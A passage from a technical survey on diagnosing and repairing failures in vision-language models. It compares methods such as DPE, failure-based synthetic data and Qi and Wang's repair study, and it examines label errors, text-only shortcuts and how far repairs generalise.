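The method takes a lot of compute. Training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and generating the data took another 63 hours, for a total of about 1,470 GPU-hours before any fine-tuning of the target model.

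### Letting a diagnosis choose the training data

AuditDM's auditor goes wherever disagreement is easiest to provoke. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Spots to Gains*, begin with a diagnosis and use it to decide what the next batch of training data should contain. They call their method Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution (DPE). Each round has five steps:

1. **Diagnose.** Draw 200 questions at random from a pool of 47,000 and have the target answer them. A stronger VLM, Qwen-VL-Max, scores the reasoning and the answers, calculates accuracy in each of 12 categories, and describes recurring errors, such as ignoring the units on a chart's axis. The categories include charts, geometry, medical images and maps.
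2. **Set the mixture.** Give each category a weight that depends on its accuracy, and divide by the sum of the weights to get its share of the new data.
3. **Generate.** One software agent, a program built on a large model, plans each example. Another searches the web for a suitable image and may crop it, add text or combine it with others. A third writes the question and answer, and a fourth rejects examples that are in the wrong category, lack information or have no checkable answer.
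4. **Train.** Update the target with GRPO. The target writes several answers to each question, and correct answers score higher than wrong ones.
5. **Repeat.** Diagnose the updated model again.

In AuditDM, GRPO trains the model that looks for failures, while in DPE it trains the model that has them. This limits which failures DPE can repair. Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed. Jia and colleagues derive a lower bound on how far the best possible update would move the model on that question:

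$$\text{KL} \geq \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

KL measures the difference between the model's answers before and after the update, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The bound is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1, so only questions of moderate difficulty are kept. If the model fails on a question every time, all its attempts get the same score and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This training therefore can't use the most consistent failures unless the agents write easier questions about the same weakness. AuditDM's fine-tuning doesn't have this limit because the correct answer comes from outside the target model.

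The diagnosis is also imprecise. If the 200 questions were spread evenly, each category would have about 17. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{17}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points. The difference between two such categories has a standard error of about 17 points, so a category that is really 15 points weaker than another would look stronger about one time in five. Random sampling makes the rarer categories less certain still. The pool has 47,000 questions, and drawing 2,000 of them would cut the error to about 4 points for little more than the cost of running and grading the extra answers.

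### Did the diagnosis help?

Jia and colleagues ran three rounds on two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks, including CharXiv, which has questions about charts from scientific papers, and MathVision, which has math problems with figures.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average of 11 | 57.29 | 58.47 | 58.68 | 59.29 |
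| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CharXiv | 36.80 | 37.70 | 38.10 | 40.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVision | 25.89 | 26.28 | 26.41 | 26.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, average of 11 | 65.64 | 67.48 | 67.72 | 68.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CharXiv | 47.20 | 47.90 | 46.50 | 48.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVision | 51.97 | 52.04 | 55.03 | 53.88 |

The first round produced more than half of the average gain on both models. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MMStar benchmark rose by 10.9 points, about 40% of its total improvement across benchmarks. A jump that large from a few thousand examples may partly reflect better-formatted answers.

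The researchers repeated the three rounds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the diagnosis, and again without the tools for finding and editing images. CharXiv accuracy ended at 36.7% without the diagnosis, slightly below where it started, and at 38.1% without the image tools, compared with 40.91% for the full method. Taken at face value, the diagnosis added 4.2 percentage points and the image tools added 2.8.

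The 40.91 looks doubtful, though. Every other reported CharXiv score is a multiple of 0.1 points, as it would be on a test of 1,000 questions. The reported average for that round is also 59.29, but the 11 listed scores average 59.51. A CharXiv score of 38.5 would fix both problems. The published numbers don't show what happened, but if the score was 38.5, the image tools added only 0.4 points and the diagnosis 1.8. The standard error of one score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points.

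On MathVision, the full method scored 0.5 points higher than the version without the diagnosis and 0.3 points higher than the version without image tools, leads of 16 and 10 questions out of 3,040. Jia and colleagues also argue that scores rose in the areas the diagnosis had emphasised. They cite CharXiv, which rose from 36.8% to 37.7% (nine questions) after an increase in chart data, and MathVision, which rose by four questions after an increase in mathematical data.

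Two of the approaches compared with DPE used more data but did not target it at failures. VisPlay, which trains a model on questions generated from a fixed set of images, used 8,000 examples a round, about twice as many as DPE, and averaged 58.33%. A model trained on the full pool of 47,000 questions scored 0.6 to 1.6 points below DPE on the four benchmarks reported. But DPE's agents ran on strong commercial models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its advantage may come from better questions and answers as much as from the diagnosis.

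Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all worked as agents in DPE's pipeline, also rated the quality of its questions at 4.7 to 5.0 out of 5, against 3.3 to 3.8 for VisPlay's. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that when a VLM reviews its own reading of a screen, it confirms true and false entries at nearly the same rate. Ratings by people, or by a model outside the pipeline, would be more convincing.

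### Writing new lessons from each mistake

A strong model can also write new training examples based on another model's individual mistakes. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, used GPT-4o to do this for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran both models on the training questions of four benchmarks and kept the questions that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right. For each, GPT-4o described the image, explained the likely cause of the error, and wrote ten new questions with answers. Some new questions used the original image, while others came with a description from which an image generator made ten pictures, so one failure could produce 100 examples.

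GPT-4o then rated every example from 1 to 3, and the researchers kept only the 3s. This removed 5% of the infographic examples, which used real images, and 81% of those with generated images from VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. The final set had 553,992 examples. Three of the researchers checked 200 by hand and rated the answers' correctness 2.78 out of 3 on average.

They retrained LLaVA on its usual 624,610 examples plus some of the new ones. As a control, they instead added the same number of real examples from the benchmark's training set. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

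| Benchmark | No added data | Real examples | Same number of generated examples | Most generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

At equal size, the generated data did slightly worse than real data on InfoVQA and better on the other two benchmarks. The seven-point lead on OK-VQA is weaker evidence for generated data than its size suggests, because LLaVA's standard training mix already includes OK-VQA questions and the control probably repeated many of them. GPT-4o could also generate more examples than the benchmarks had. On InfoVQA, training on 86,000 generated examples gave a score 2.7 points higher than training on the 10,074 real ones.

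This control shows that generated examples can replace real ones, but not that basing them on failures helped. Testing that would require GPT-4o to write the same number of examples from randomly chosen questions. The closest substitute is a comparison with other generated datasets, each with 62,461 examples. The failure-based set scored highest on the three benchmarks that had supplied the failures, by 1.6 to 5.0 points, but on none of the other five.

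In one experiment on a single type of failure, researchers added 10,579 training examples based on LLaVA's object-recognition errors, then tested the model on six image-classification datasets recast as multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 39.6% to 96.4% on telling cats from dogs and from 20.6% to 52.0% on iNaturalist's plants and animals. On the other four datasets, it changed by between −0.9 and +5.4 points. Random guessing would score about 50% on cats and dogs, so LLaVA's initial 39.6% suggests it had trouble with the question format rather than with recognizing the animals. The experiment had no control arm, so other short-answer training might have fixed that problem too.

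Accuracy fell by 2% on InfoVQA and 6.5% on OK-VQA when a weaker tutor, Qwen2-VL-7B, wrote the examples instead of GPT-4o. Training on unfiltered examples also lowered accuracy, which suggests that GPT-4o's ratings of its own examples were useful, although they may have missed errors that GPT-4o makes consistently.

### Searching for weaknesses that nobody listed

The methods above use fixed benchmarks, chosen categories or a disagreement score. *VisionPsy-Nano* combines two kinds of search to repair a VLM with 460 million weights, small enough to run on a phone. *Passive mining* runs the model on every question in its training pool and keeps the wrong answers where the stored label is reliable. *Active discovery* uses a stronger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, as the teacher to look for failures that the pool doesn't contain.

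The researchers gave the teacher a starting catalogue of 13 suspected weaknesses, such as misreading small numbers. In each round, a program sampled 21 images, favouring the data sources on which the model was failing most:

$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{r}_s$$

Here $\hat{r}_s$ is the failure rate so far on source *s*, $|S|$ is the number of sources (52), and $\epsilon$ is 0.35. The first term gives every source some chance of being sampled. A source with a 90% failure rate was about 1.8 times as likely to supply an image as one with 50%. For each image, the teacher wrote up to four questions aimed at known weaknesses and graded the answers. It rewrote the catalogue at the end of the round.

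Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% as failed or partly failed. It added 24 new weaknesses to the catalogue, including confusing rows with columns in tables and inventing errors when asked to spot mistakes in a text. All 24 had appeared by round 51, and almost 11,000 more graded answers produced no others, which may mean the search had found most of what this teacher could find. The researchers note that a failure the teacher can't detect never enters the catalogue. The teacher also wrote the questions and expected answers, so some of the answers it marked as failures may reflect its own errors.

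The training data had a stronger safeguard. The teacher had to keep the trusted answer of each mined failure and could only add an explanation, reword the question, or write a harder question whose answer the image fully determined. It then answered each new question several times without seeing the expected answer, and the researchers discarded any question it answered inconsistently. This removes occasional mistakes but would miss consistent misreadings, and VLMs tend to repeat their errors.

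The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model for each of six groups of weaknesses, then merged the six copies into one. The merging method, TIES, drops small weight changes from each copy and, for each weight, averages only the remaining changes that go in the same direction. As a control, the researchers trained a set of copies on the same amount of random data.

| Model | Documents and text | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions and reliability |
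|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before targeted training | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Best copy, random data | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Best copy, targeted data | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| Six targeted copies merged | 73.4 | 61.5 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

The best targeted copy beat the best random copy in all four areas, but only the 2.2-point lead on documents was large. Over the whole project, the average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. Two stages of broader training before the diagnosis produced 6.4 of those 7.4 points, and training the targeted copies and merging them added the other 1.0.

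The benchmarks did not detect that the merged model got stuck repeating itself more often. On 395 prompts that called for long answers, it did so 17 times, compared with 4 for the original model. The researchers don't report the rate just before the targeted training, so the broader training stages before it may have caused some or all of the increase. After they trained the model to prefer clean answers over repetitive ones to the same prompts, it got stuck once.

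## Does success on held-out failures show that a model was repaired?

Repair accuracy, the score on held-out mined failures, is the most direct check on a repair. Qi and Wang repaired Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM from Alibaba, on its own mined failures, and its repair accuracy rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. When they left out a step that removes wrong labels, repair accuracy still reached 76.0%, but the model did worse than the original on a test of the same kinds of question that wasn't limited to mined failures.

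### From mined failures to training data

The questions came in pairs about the same photograph that differed in one detail and had opposite answers, such as "Is there a white drape in the image?" and "Is there a purple drape in the image?" A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly, so a model that always answered yes scored zero. A program generated the pairs from the annotations of two public photo collections, COCO and GQA. The pairs covered five types of question: object presence, colour, count, position relative to another object, and negation, as in "In the image, is there no toaster to the left of a knife?"

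The repair had four steps:

1. Run the model on the generated pairs and record a failure whenever at least one answer contradicts the stored label. In the larger of two rounds, with 2.5 million pairs, the model failed on 22.2%, ranging from 6.7% for counting to 53.7% for spatial relations.
2. Show each question and its photograph to three commercial VLMs (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) without the stored label. Keep the pair only if the majority answer matches the stored label on both questions.
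3. Fill in a template to make a training answer that begins with yes or no and then states the fact, such as "No, there is one toilet, not six."
4. Train with LoRA on 12,000 of the surviving pairs, 2,400 of each type, mixed with an equal number of replay examples. Two thirds of the replay answers are the original model's own.

The researchers held back 3,000 more verified pairs on other photographs. They used half of these while developing the recipe and tested repaired models on the other half only after the recipe was final. Repair accuracy was 82.8% on one half and 82.9% on the other, so tuning the recipe didn't inflate the figure.

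### Wrong labels among the recorded failures

Before any filtering, one of the two researchers checked 100 mined failures, 20 of each type, against the photographs. Of these, 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong stored label, and 18 were ambiguous. Colour questions had the most wrong labels, 10 out of 20.

Mining concentrates wrong labels, because a correct answer scored against a wrong label looks just like a failure. Suppose that a share *e* of yes/no labels are wrong and that the model is truly right on a share *a* of questions. A recorded failure is either a wrong label that the model contradicted or a real error on a correct label. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, wrong labels account for this share of the recorded failures:

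$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The share of a model's recorded failures that are really annotators' mistakes grows as the model improves. If 5% of labels are wrong, that share is 32% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 63% for one that is right 97% of the time.

In practice, annotators' and models' mistakes partly overlap, because a confusing picture can mislead both. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. On images that showed an ImageNet object but had the wrong original label, the ten models they tested matched the corrected labels only 29% to 46% of the time. If the model in the example were right on 40% of the mislabelled questions instead of 90%, wrong labels would account for 17% of its recorded failures instead of 32%.

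Measured shares are often higher than that. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a classifier with 3 billion weights made on part of ImageNet and judged 298 of them (44%) to be correct, unclear or the fault of the label. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some visual questions after a single look to save time. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in COCO photographs, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong. Under corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. The system gives a quick answer only when it rates that answer as reliable, so real errors were bound to be scarce.

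Test sets built from one model's failures show a similar concentration of label errors. ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Volkov and colleagues took the images that two dissimilar models labeled the same way and measured how often that label differed from the dataset's. They subtracted the rate at which the two models are wrong together on ordinary ImageNet images. The difference was 12 percentage points for ImageNet-A and 6 for ImageNet V2, which isn't a collection of model failures. Some of the 12 points may be model errors rather than label errors, because the two models probably make more shared mistakes on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs.

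COCO, which supplied many of the questions in the repair study, contains labelling errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the 500 photographs behind POPE. Among questions with the stored answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the stored answer "no". In one photograph, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle.

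COCO's annotators also left out many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people judge each object in COCO's 5,000 validation images and ended up with 40% more objects. Most of the additions were small or uncertain. The missing objects equal 44.1% of the original annotations, or 7.3% counting only those at least 40 pixels tall and clear to most annotators. Omissions matter most for counting questions and for detectors.

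The three judges removed most of the bad pairs. They kept 35 of the 100 audited failures, of which 30 were model errors, four were ambiguous and one had a wrong label. They also rejected 15 of the 45 model errors, 12 of them because a majority of the judges contradicted a correct label. Failures hard enough to mislead the judges therefore tend to be missing from both the training data and the held-out test, so repair accuracy describes the easier ones that remain.

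The filter may do less well on other data, because the researchers calibrated it on these same 100 failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that two model judges missed almost all the wrong labels that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A. Some errors also reached the training data in the repair study. Of 200 training answers that a researcher checked, 88% were correct and 5% stated something false, most often a wrong count.

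### Why accuracy on failures hides new errors

Let *a* be the share of test items that the model gets right before the repair, *b* the share of those that it gets wrong afterwards, and *r* the share of its original errors that it now gets right. Accuracy after the repair is

$$A' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r$$

On held-out failures, *a* should be zero, which leaves only *r*. In this study, *a* was 10% because the researchers worded the instruction slightly differently in mining and in testing, which flipped some answers the model had been nearly undecided about.

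To estimate *b*, Qi and Wang built an unconditioned test. They sampled pairs of each type from everything the program had generated, using only photographs that appeared nowhere else in the study. One researcher answered the questions from the photographs, without seeing the stored labels or any model's output. They dropped pairs that the researcher could not answer or gave the same answer for both halves, which left 747 of the 1,276 labelled pairs, about 150 of each type. No second person checked the labels, but the researcher gave the same answer both times to 194 of 200 questions that came up twice.

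The original model got 87.4% of these pairs right. The verified repair broke 4.9% of its correct answers and fixed 73.8% of its errors:

$$0.874 \times (1-0.049) + 0.126 \times 0.738 = 0.924$$

The verified repair fixed about 69 pairs and broke about 32. The repair on unverified failures broke 17.6% of the correct answers and ended at 80.8% accuracy. Solving the equation for *r*, the share of errors fixed, gives about 70%. This repair therefore fixed about 66 pairs, nearly as many as the verified one, but broke about 115.

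The equation also shows how much damage a repair can do before it lowers accuracy:

$$b < \frac{1-a}{a}\,r$$

The limit is 10.6% for this model, with *r* at 73.8%, and 2.3% for a model that starts at 97%. The more accurate a model is before repair, the fewer correct answers the repair can break before it does more harm than good, and the weaker the score on held-out failures is as evidence of whether the repair helped.

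The table compares the repairs with several controls, with scores in percent. VisMin is a public set of images edited to differ in one small detail, and the researchers converted it to the same question format. The black-image scores are the share of held-out failures a model gets right without the photograph.

| Training data | Repair accuracy | Repair accuracy, black image | Unconditioned accuracy | Correct answers broken |
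|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0 | 1.9 | 87.4 | – |
| Replay examples only | 9.9 | 1.5 | 85.3 | 3.5 |
| VisMin | 27.0 | 8.7 | 84.5 | 6.2 |
| Random verified pairs | 73.4 | 32.7 | 92.0 | 4.3 |
| Unverified failures | 76.0 | 48.8 | 80.8 | 17.6 |
| Verified failures | 82.8 | 47.5 | 92.4 | 4.9 |

Unconditioned accuracy also doesn't measure accuracy in real use, because the test gives each question type equal weight and the filter on human answers removed the unclear cases. For spatial relations, the researchers labelled 372 pairs and kept 150. They dropped most of the others because the answer was impossible to tell from the photograph or was the same for both questions.

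### Getting the answer from the wording

Held-out failures share wording patterns with the failures used for training, and a model can learn these patterns without learning to see better. The researchers fitted simple logistic regression classifiers to the text of the training questions. These classifiers used no images, yet they got 73.2% of the held-out failure pairs right, compared with 82.8% for the repaired VLM. They got 67.3% of the unconditioned pairs right.

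One cue was the grammar of the questions. The program generated "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" but "Are there exactly six toilets in the image?", so only questions about a count of one were singular. Answering yes to every singular question and no to every plural one solves 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs. The repaired model answered 76.6% of these pairs correctly when given a black image.

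The cue for negation came from the mining. When a picture contains a lamp, the answer to "Is there no lamp?" is no, and 281 of the 300 held-out negation pairs were about objects that were present. Always answering yes to plain questions and no to negated ones would get 93.7% of the pairs right, which is exactly what the text classifiers scored. On the unconditioned test, where half of the negated statements are about absent objects, the classifiers fell to 50%.

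Template questions in other fields have the same weakness. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer 2. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports that a VLM fine-tuned on questions about surgical images named the action being performed with 79.4% accuracy, and with 72.6% accuracy when the images were removed.

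Ordinary benchmarks can leak answers too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 visual questions without the images, and 2,190 of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since many questions were multiple choice and all five models had a chance to guess. Leakage of this size is avoidable. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which controlled how questions were phrased, models scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

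A model that scores high without the image may still use the image when it has one. A black picture is an unusual input, and the model may rely on wording only when the picture shows nothing useful. A better test uses questions whose wording points to the wrong answer. Qi and Wang picked out the 244 unconditioned pairs that the text classifiers got wrong. The original model scored 84.8% on these and the repaired model 82.4%, a difference that could be chance. On the spatial pairs among them, however, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%. The repaired model can't have got those right from the wording, so the spatial repair uses the image.

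### Which types of question improved

Nearly all of the gain on the unconditioned test came from spatial relations. The table gives accuracy by type, in percent.

| Question type | Original model | Verified repair | Unverified repair | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 66.7 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 68.0 |
| Presence | 95.9 | 96.6 | 90.0 | 70.7 |
| Colour | 88.0 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 54.0 |
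| Count | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 94.0 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 79.7 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Negation, absent objects only | 88.0 | 65.9 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

The original model was correct on 91.8% of left/right pairs but only 42.9% of above/below pairs. The repair raised these to 98.1% and 95.6%.

On negation, repair accuracy wrongly suggests that the model improved overall. The repaired model answered 88.9% of the held-out negation failures correctly, but its accuracy on negations not selected for failure fell by nine points. The whole loss came from negations about absent objects. Only 146 of the 2,400 negation pairs in the training data, or 6%, concerned absent objects, and the model learned to answer as though the object were there.

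The researchers traced this by measuring the model's preference for the correct answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers. They split this preference into the part the model has with a black image and the part the real image adds. For negations about absent objects, the repair lowered the black-image part by 10.3 and raised the real image's part by only 3.9. The model used the picture somewhat more, but not enough to overcome what it had learned from the wording.

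Even an unconditioned test can miss this loss if too few of its negations concern absent objects. Accuracy on negations about present objects rose by 4.3 points, from 89.3% to 93.6%, while accuracy on those about absent objects fell by 22.1 points. These changes cancel when about 16% of the negations concern absent objects, so a test with the 6% found in the training data would have shown an overall improvement.

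Wrong labels made the shortcut much worse. The unverified model was right on 4.0% of negations about absent objects, about the same as the text classifiers. On held-out negation failures, it did slightly better with a black image than with the real one. This is probably because the wording predicts the label better than the picture does when many labels contradict the picture. The judges disagreed with the label on 62% of the 3,202 unverified training pairs that they had also examined. The problem did not show up on any of the five benchmarks used during development, and the unverified model scored within 0.7 points of the verified one on each.

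### Did choosing failures help?

To see what mining contributed, the researchers trained a control model on 12,000 verified pairs drawn at random within each question type, regardless of whether the model failed on them. Its repair accuracy was about nine points lower than the targeted model's. On the unconditioned test, the control scored 92.0% and the targeted model from the matching run scored 92.8%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points in favour of targeting to 0.8 points against it. On spatial relations, the model scored 96.0% after training on random pairs, almost the same as the 96.8% it scored after training on mined failures.

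This control was still substantially targeted. It used the same five question types and templates, and 22.9% of its pairs, roughly 2,750, happened to be failures of the original model. Knowing that the model was bad at "above" and "below" may have helped, while selecting the individual pairs it got wrong added little. Random pairs also need less verification per usable pair, because the judges kept 72.5% of them, compared with 33.1% of the mined failures.

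Training on random pairs lowered accuracy on different kinds of question. About 23% of the random pairs' negations asked about the existence of an absent object, and the model trained on them kept its 96.0% accuracy on such questions, while the targeted model fell to 72.0%. But the random data had only eight negations about spatial relations with absent objects, and accuracy on questions of that kind dropped from 72.0% to 16.0%. Each score comes from 25 pairs, so 16% is four correct answers. In both arms, accuracy dropped on kinds of question that the training data barely covered.

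Repair accuracy is a poor guide to the training recipe as well. A training answer averages about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only the first, yes or no, determines the score. If that token gets weight *w* and each of the others weight 1, its share of the loss for an answer of *L* tokens is

$$\frac{w}{w+L-1}$$

which is 9.2% for *w* = 1 and 16.9% for *w* = 2, the value in the final recipe. Training on a bare yes or no puts all the weight on the decision, and it raised repair accuracy to 84.0%. It also made the model answer yes more often. On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, precision (the share of yes answers that are right) fell from 92.4% to 81.3%. Leaving out replay gave a repair accuracy of 84.1% and a precision of 66.6%.

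The unconditioned test did not expose this either. Both variants scored nearly a point higher on it than the chosen recipe. The test uses the same annotations and templates as the training data, so a model can do well on it while getting worse at yes/no questions written by other people. Qi and Wang had set a selection rule in advance, based on repair accuracy. The bare answers won under that rule, but Qi and Wang used their judgement to override it.

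### New wording and new photographs

The repaired model lost part of its gain when the researchers reworded the held-out failures with new templates. Repair accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4% overall and from 92.9% to 76.8% for spatial relations. The original model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 25.1%, so some of the mined failures had depended on how the question was worded. On the unconditioned spatial pairs, paraphrasing lowered the repaired model's accuracy from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0%. Swapping the two objects, so that "a car above a skateboard" becomes "a skateboard below a car", lowered the repaired model's accuracy by only 2.3 points.

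These are still template questions about COCO and GQA photographs. To test the model on new pictures, the researchers used the What'sUp dataset, which shows the same two objects in four arrangements, such as a scarf on, under, left of and right of a table. They asked about each photograph twice, once with the true relation and once with its opposite. The original model got both questions right for 84.5% of the 103 photographs of one object under another, and the repaired model did so for 26.4%. The repaired model correctly agreed that the object was underneath, but for 70.3% of these photographs it also agreed that the object was on top.

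None of the 24,000 repair questions contained the word "under", while "above" and "below" each appeared more than 1,800 times. When the researchers asked about the same photographs using "below" and "above", the repaired model was right on 99.6%. But on photographs of one object on top of another, it agreed that the object was "above" in only 46.0% of cases, down from 99.0%. The spatial training pairs weren't the only source of the error, because a model trained without the questions about left, right, above and below still wrongly agreed with "on" for 79.6% of the "under" photographs.

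The repaired model does about as well as the original when it has to choose the right caption out of four, which is the format What'sUp was designed for. It scored 97.7% overall, compared with 97.6% for the original, and chose correctly for every "under" photograph. The repaired model can therefore still distinguish the arrangements, but the repair disrupted how it answers yes/no questions about them. Testing only caption choice would not have revealed this problem.

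### Tasks that the repair never trained

Part of another public benchmark shows a model two images that differ in one spatial relation and asks which image matches a caption, then repeats the question with the opposite caption. The original model got both captions right in 74.3% of 622 cases. After the repair, it did so in 49.6%, averaged over five runs. A model trained on the replay examples alone scored 48.4%, so the drop occurs even without the mined failures.

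The original model usually described both images before choosing, in a median of 131 tokens. The repaired model answered with a bare "First" or "Second". Accuracy on both captions is the share of cases where the model picks different images for the two captions, multiplied by its accuracy in those cases:

$$0.772 \times 0.963 = 0.743 \qquad\qquad 0.486 \times 0.970 = 0.471$$

The left product is for the original model, and the right product is for one run of the repaired model. When the repaired model chose different images for the two captions, it was as accurate as before, but in half of the cases it chose the same image for both. The replay data may have taught it to give short answers, since a third of the examples kept short answers from public datasets, mostly yes or no.

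The researchers also registered four outside benchmarks, with their scoring rules, before testing any repaired model on them. The repair raised scores by 2.9 points on CV-Bench 2D, which tests counting and spatial relations, and lowered them by 3.3 points on BLINK, a collection of visual perception tasks. It made no clear difference on the other two.

The CV-Bench gain is weak evidence of better spatial understanding, because replay alone gained 1.8 points and much of the improvement was in counting. Models can also improve on CV-Bench without using the images. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of the benchmark's questions, and it improved by 13 points on the rest. The drop on BLINK was mainly on two-image tasks, where the repaired model scored 10.8 points worse on average. It scored 0.4 points better on single-image tasks.

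Answer formatting can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. On MMBench, the repaired model appeared to gain 6.5 points. The official scoring program couldn't parse 7.4% of the original model's answers, which were often full sentences, but it could parse nearly all of the repaired model's. When a language model extracted the answers instead, the original scored 85.6% and the repaired model 85.3%.

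They tried two remedies for the two-image problem. The simpler one was to ask the repaired model to describe each image before choosing. This recovered an average of 10.7 of the lost points over five runs, with single runs ranging from 6.1 to 15.4. The same instruction slightly lowered the original model's score, so it seems to restore a behavior that the repair training had suppressed.

The other remedy replaced 1,500 of the 12,000 replay examples with caption choices between two ordinary photographs, using the original model's own answers as targets. In the first run, the model went back to describing the images before choosing, and accuracy rose to 76.0%, slightly above the original model's. In the next four runs, which differed only in the random seed, the model kept giving short answers, and accuracy was between 55.9% and 60.8%. The average gain over the five runs was 12.4 points, with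 a 95% interval from 0.1 to 24.7, and repair accuracy did not change.

With a single run, the model would have looked fully repaired. Several of the study's other comparisons used only one run each, including the random-pairs control, the replay-only control and most of the recipe variants, and all of them involve the same model. The large effects, such as the collapse on "under" photographs, recur across runs and training sets. Differences of a point or two between recipes might not recur with a second seed.

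## How far does a repair reach beyond the slice it targets?

A detector repaired with web photographs of snowy stop signs will also have to handle signs seen through a car's camera, signs covered in mud, and roads in other countries. Repairs can carry over unevenly to new conditions. In Qi and Wang's work, most of the spatial gain remained when the wording changed, but the model's yes/no answers about objects under other objects collapsed. Comparing repairs therefore requires a scale of how much each test differs from the repair data.

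### A scale of reach

| Distance from the repair data | Example for snowy stop signs | Repairs tested there |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the slice, same source | More results from the same web search | AdaVision, HiBug2, last-layer retraining, Qi and Wang |
| The slice from another source or in other wording | Snowy signs from a car's camera | AdaVision, SafeFix, DrML, Qi and Wang |
| Other slices of the same class | Muddy or half-hidden stop signs | AdaVision, HiBug2, Qi and Wang |
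| Natural distribution shifts | Stop signs in another country | AdaVision, the guided prompts of Yeo and colleagues |
| Tasks the repair never trained | Comparing two street photographs | AuditDM, DPE, VisionPsy-Nano, Qi and Wang |

Some papers do not test whether a repair works on new images from the targeted slice. VISLIX and SafeFix scored their models on the validation images in which they had found the weak slices. The team that used group DRO on bicycles behind people reported scores for all bicycles rather than only those behind people. SafeFix and DrML do test across data sources, since they train on generated images or sentences and test on real photographs. But those photographs come from the same dataset as the model's original training images, so this shift is easier than a move to a new camera.

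Researchers seldom test a repair on other slices of the same class, although such tests could reveal that the repair is narrow. The evidence is weakest for the detector repairs, because all their scores come from the collection that supplied the repair data. It is hard to tell how far the benchmark gains of AuditDM and DPE reach beyond the targeted failures, because a broad benchmark mixes questions close to the training data with unrelated ones. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues came closer to a clean test, and their failure-based examples beat other generated datasets only on the benchmarks that had supplied the failures.

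Among studies of image classifiers, AdaVision tests repair at the most distances from the targeted slice. Repair with its targeted images beat repair with generic images by 9.1 points on other hard topics for the same classes, as large a lead as on the topics it targeted. The lead shrank to 1.9 points on out-of-distribution sets.

Training on one dataset's examples of a skill doesn't guarantee improvement on another dataset's examples of the same skill. To compare against data from their own generator, Qi and Wang trained their VLM on 12,000 image edits from the public VisMin set, converted to their own yes/no format. Of these edits, 3,000 changed a spatial relation. Accuracy on their unconditioned spatial pairs went from 66.7% to 67.8%, while training on pairs from their generator raised it to 96.8%. The two sources differ in images, wording and the relations they cover, and the experiment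 doesn't isolate the effect of each difference.

Accuracy on an outside test can also rise while accuracy on a slice falls sharply. On the negated questions in NegVQA, a public benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 69.6% after the verified repair and to 69.3% after the unverified one. But the unverified model had become wrong on 96% of the researchers' own negations about absent objects.

### Why some slices gain and others lose

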